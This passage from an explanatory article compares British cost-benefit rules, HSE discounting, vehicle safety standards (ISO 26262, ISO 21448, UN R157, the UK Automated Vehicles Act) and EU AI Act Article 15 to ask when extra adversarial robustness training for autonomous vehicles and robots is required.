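With a factor of 10, a company would have to pay for the run even if the improvement were fairly small. The factor of 2 would be well justified for a fleet with Waymo's record, since its measured risk is already low. The laboratory arm endangers nobody, so the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is enough.

The British rule also requires an engineer who wants to stop training to show that the sacrifice involved in another round would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An uncertain Δp makes that harder to show. According to the judgment quoted by HSE, the sacrifice includes time and trouble as well as money, so slower trips for passengers would count in favor of stopping.

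The two approaches also use different discount rates. The American presentation applies 7% to everything, while HSE in effect applies 1.5% to health and safety benefits. Preventing an injury ten years from now, worth $1 million at that time, counts as $508,000 today at 7% and $862,000 at 1.5%. The difference hardly matters for a controller that the company will replace within a year, but it could determine whether extra training is worth its price for a robot with a long service life.

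HSE adds that cost-benefit analysis can never be the only argument and cannot override established good practice. If adversarial testing became standard practice among makers of walking robots, a British employer could not skip it merely because a cost-benefit analysis did not justify it.

### What vehicle standards and the EU AI Act require

A company whose product does not meet a legal minimum has to keep training, change the design or keep the product off the market, even if the next round of training costs more than it saves.

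The main international standards for road vehicles focus on process and evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a perception network misreads a scene in low sun. A policy that steers badly after a small sensor error falls under ISO 21448. The goal of both standards is to remove unreasonable risk, but neither prescribes adversarial training or sets a value for ε or δ.

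Some vehicle rules do set a level of performance. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver in RAND's early-release scenario, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

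The EU AI Act is more explicit about robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Developers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backup systems. Where appropriate, they must also guard against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act does not specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how long anyone must search for one that makes it fail.

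These requirements do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law and obliges the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. Whether the requirements apply directly to a robot depends on which product law covers it.

Under all these rules, a developer has to justify its choice of disturbances. Low exploitability at ε = 0.05 would do little to persuade a regulator unless the developer could also show that foreseeable sensor errors on the road stay within that limit.
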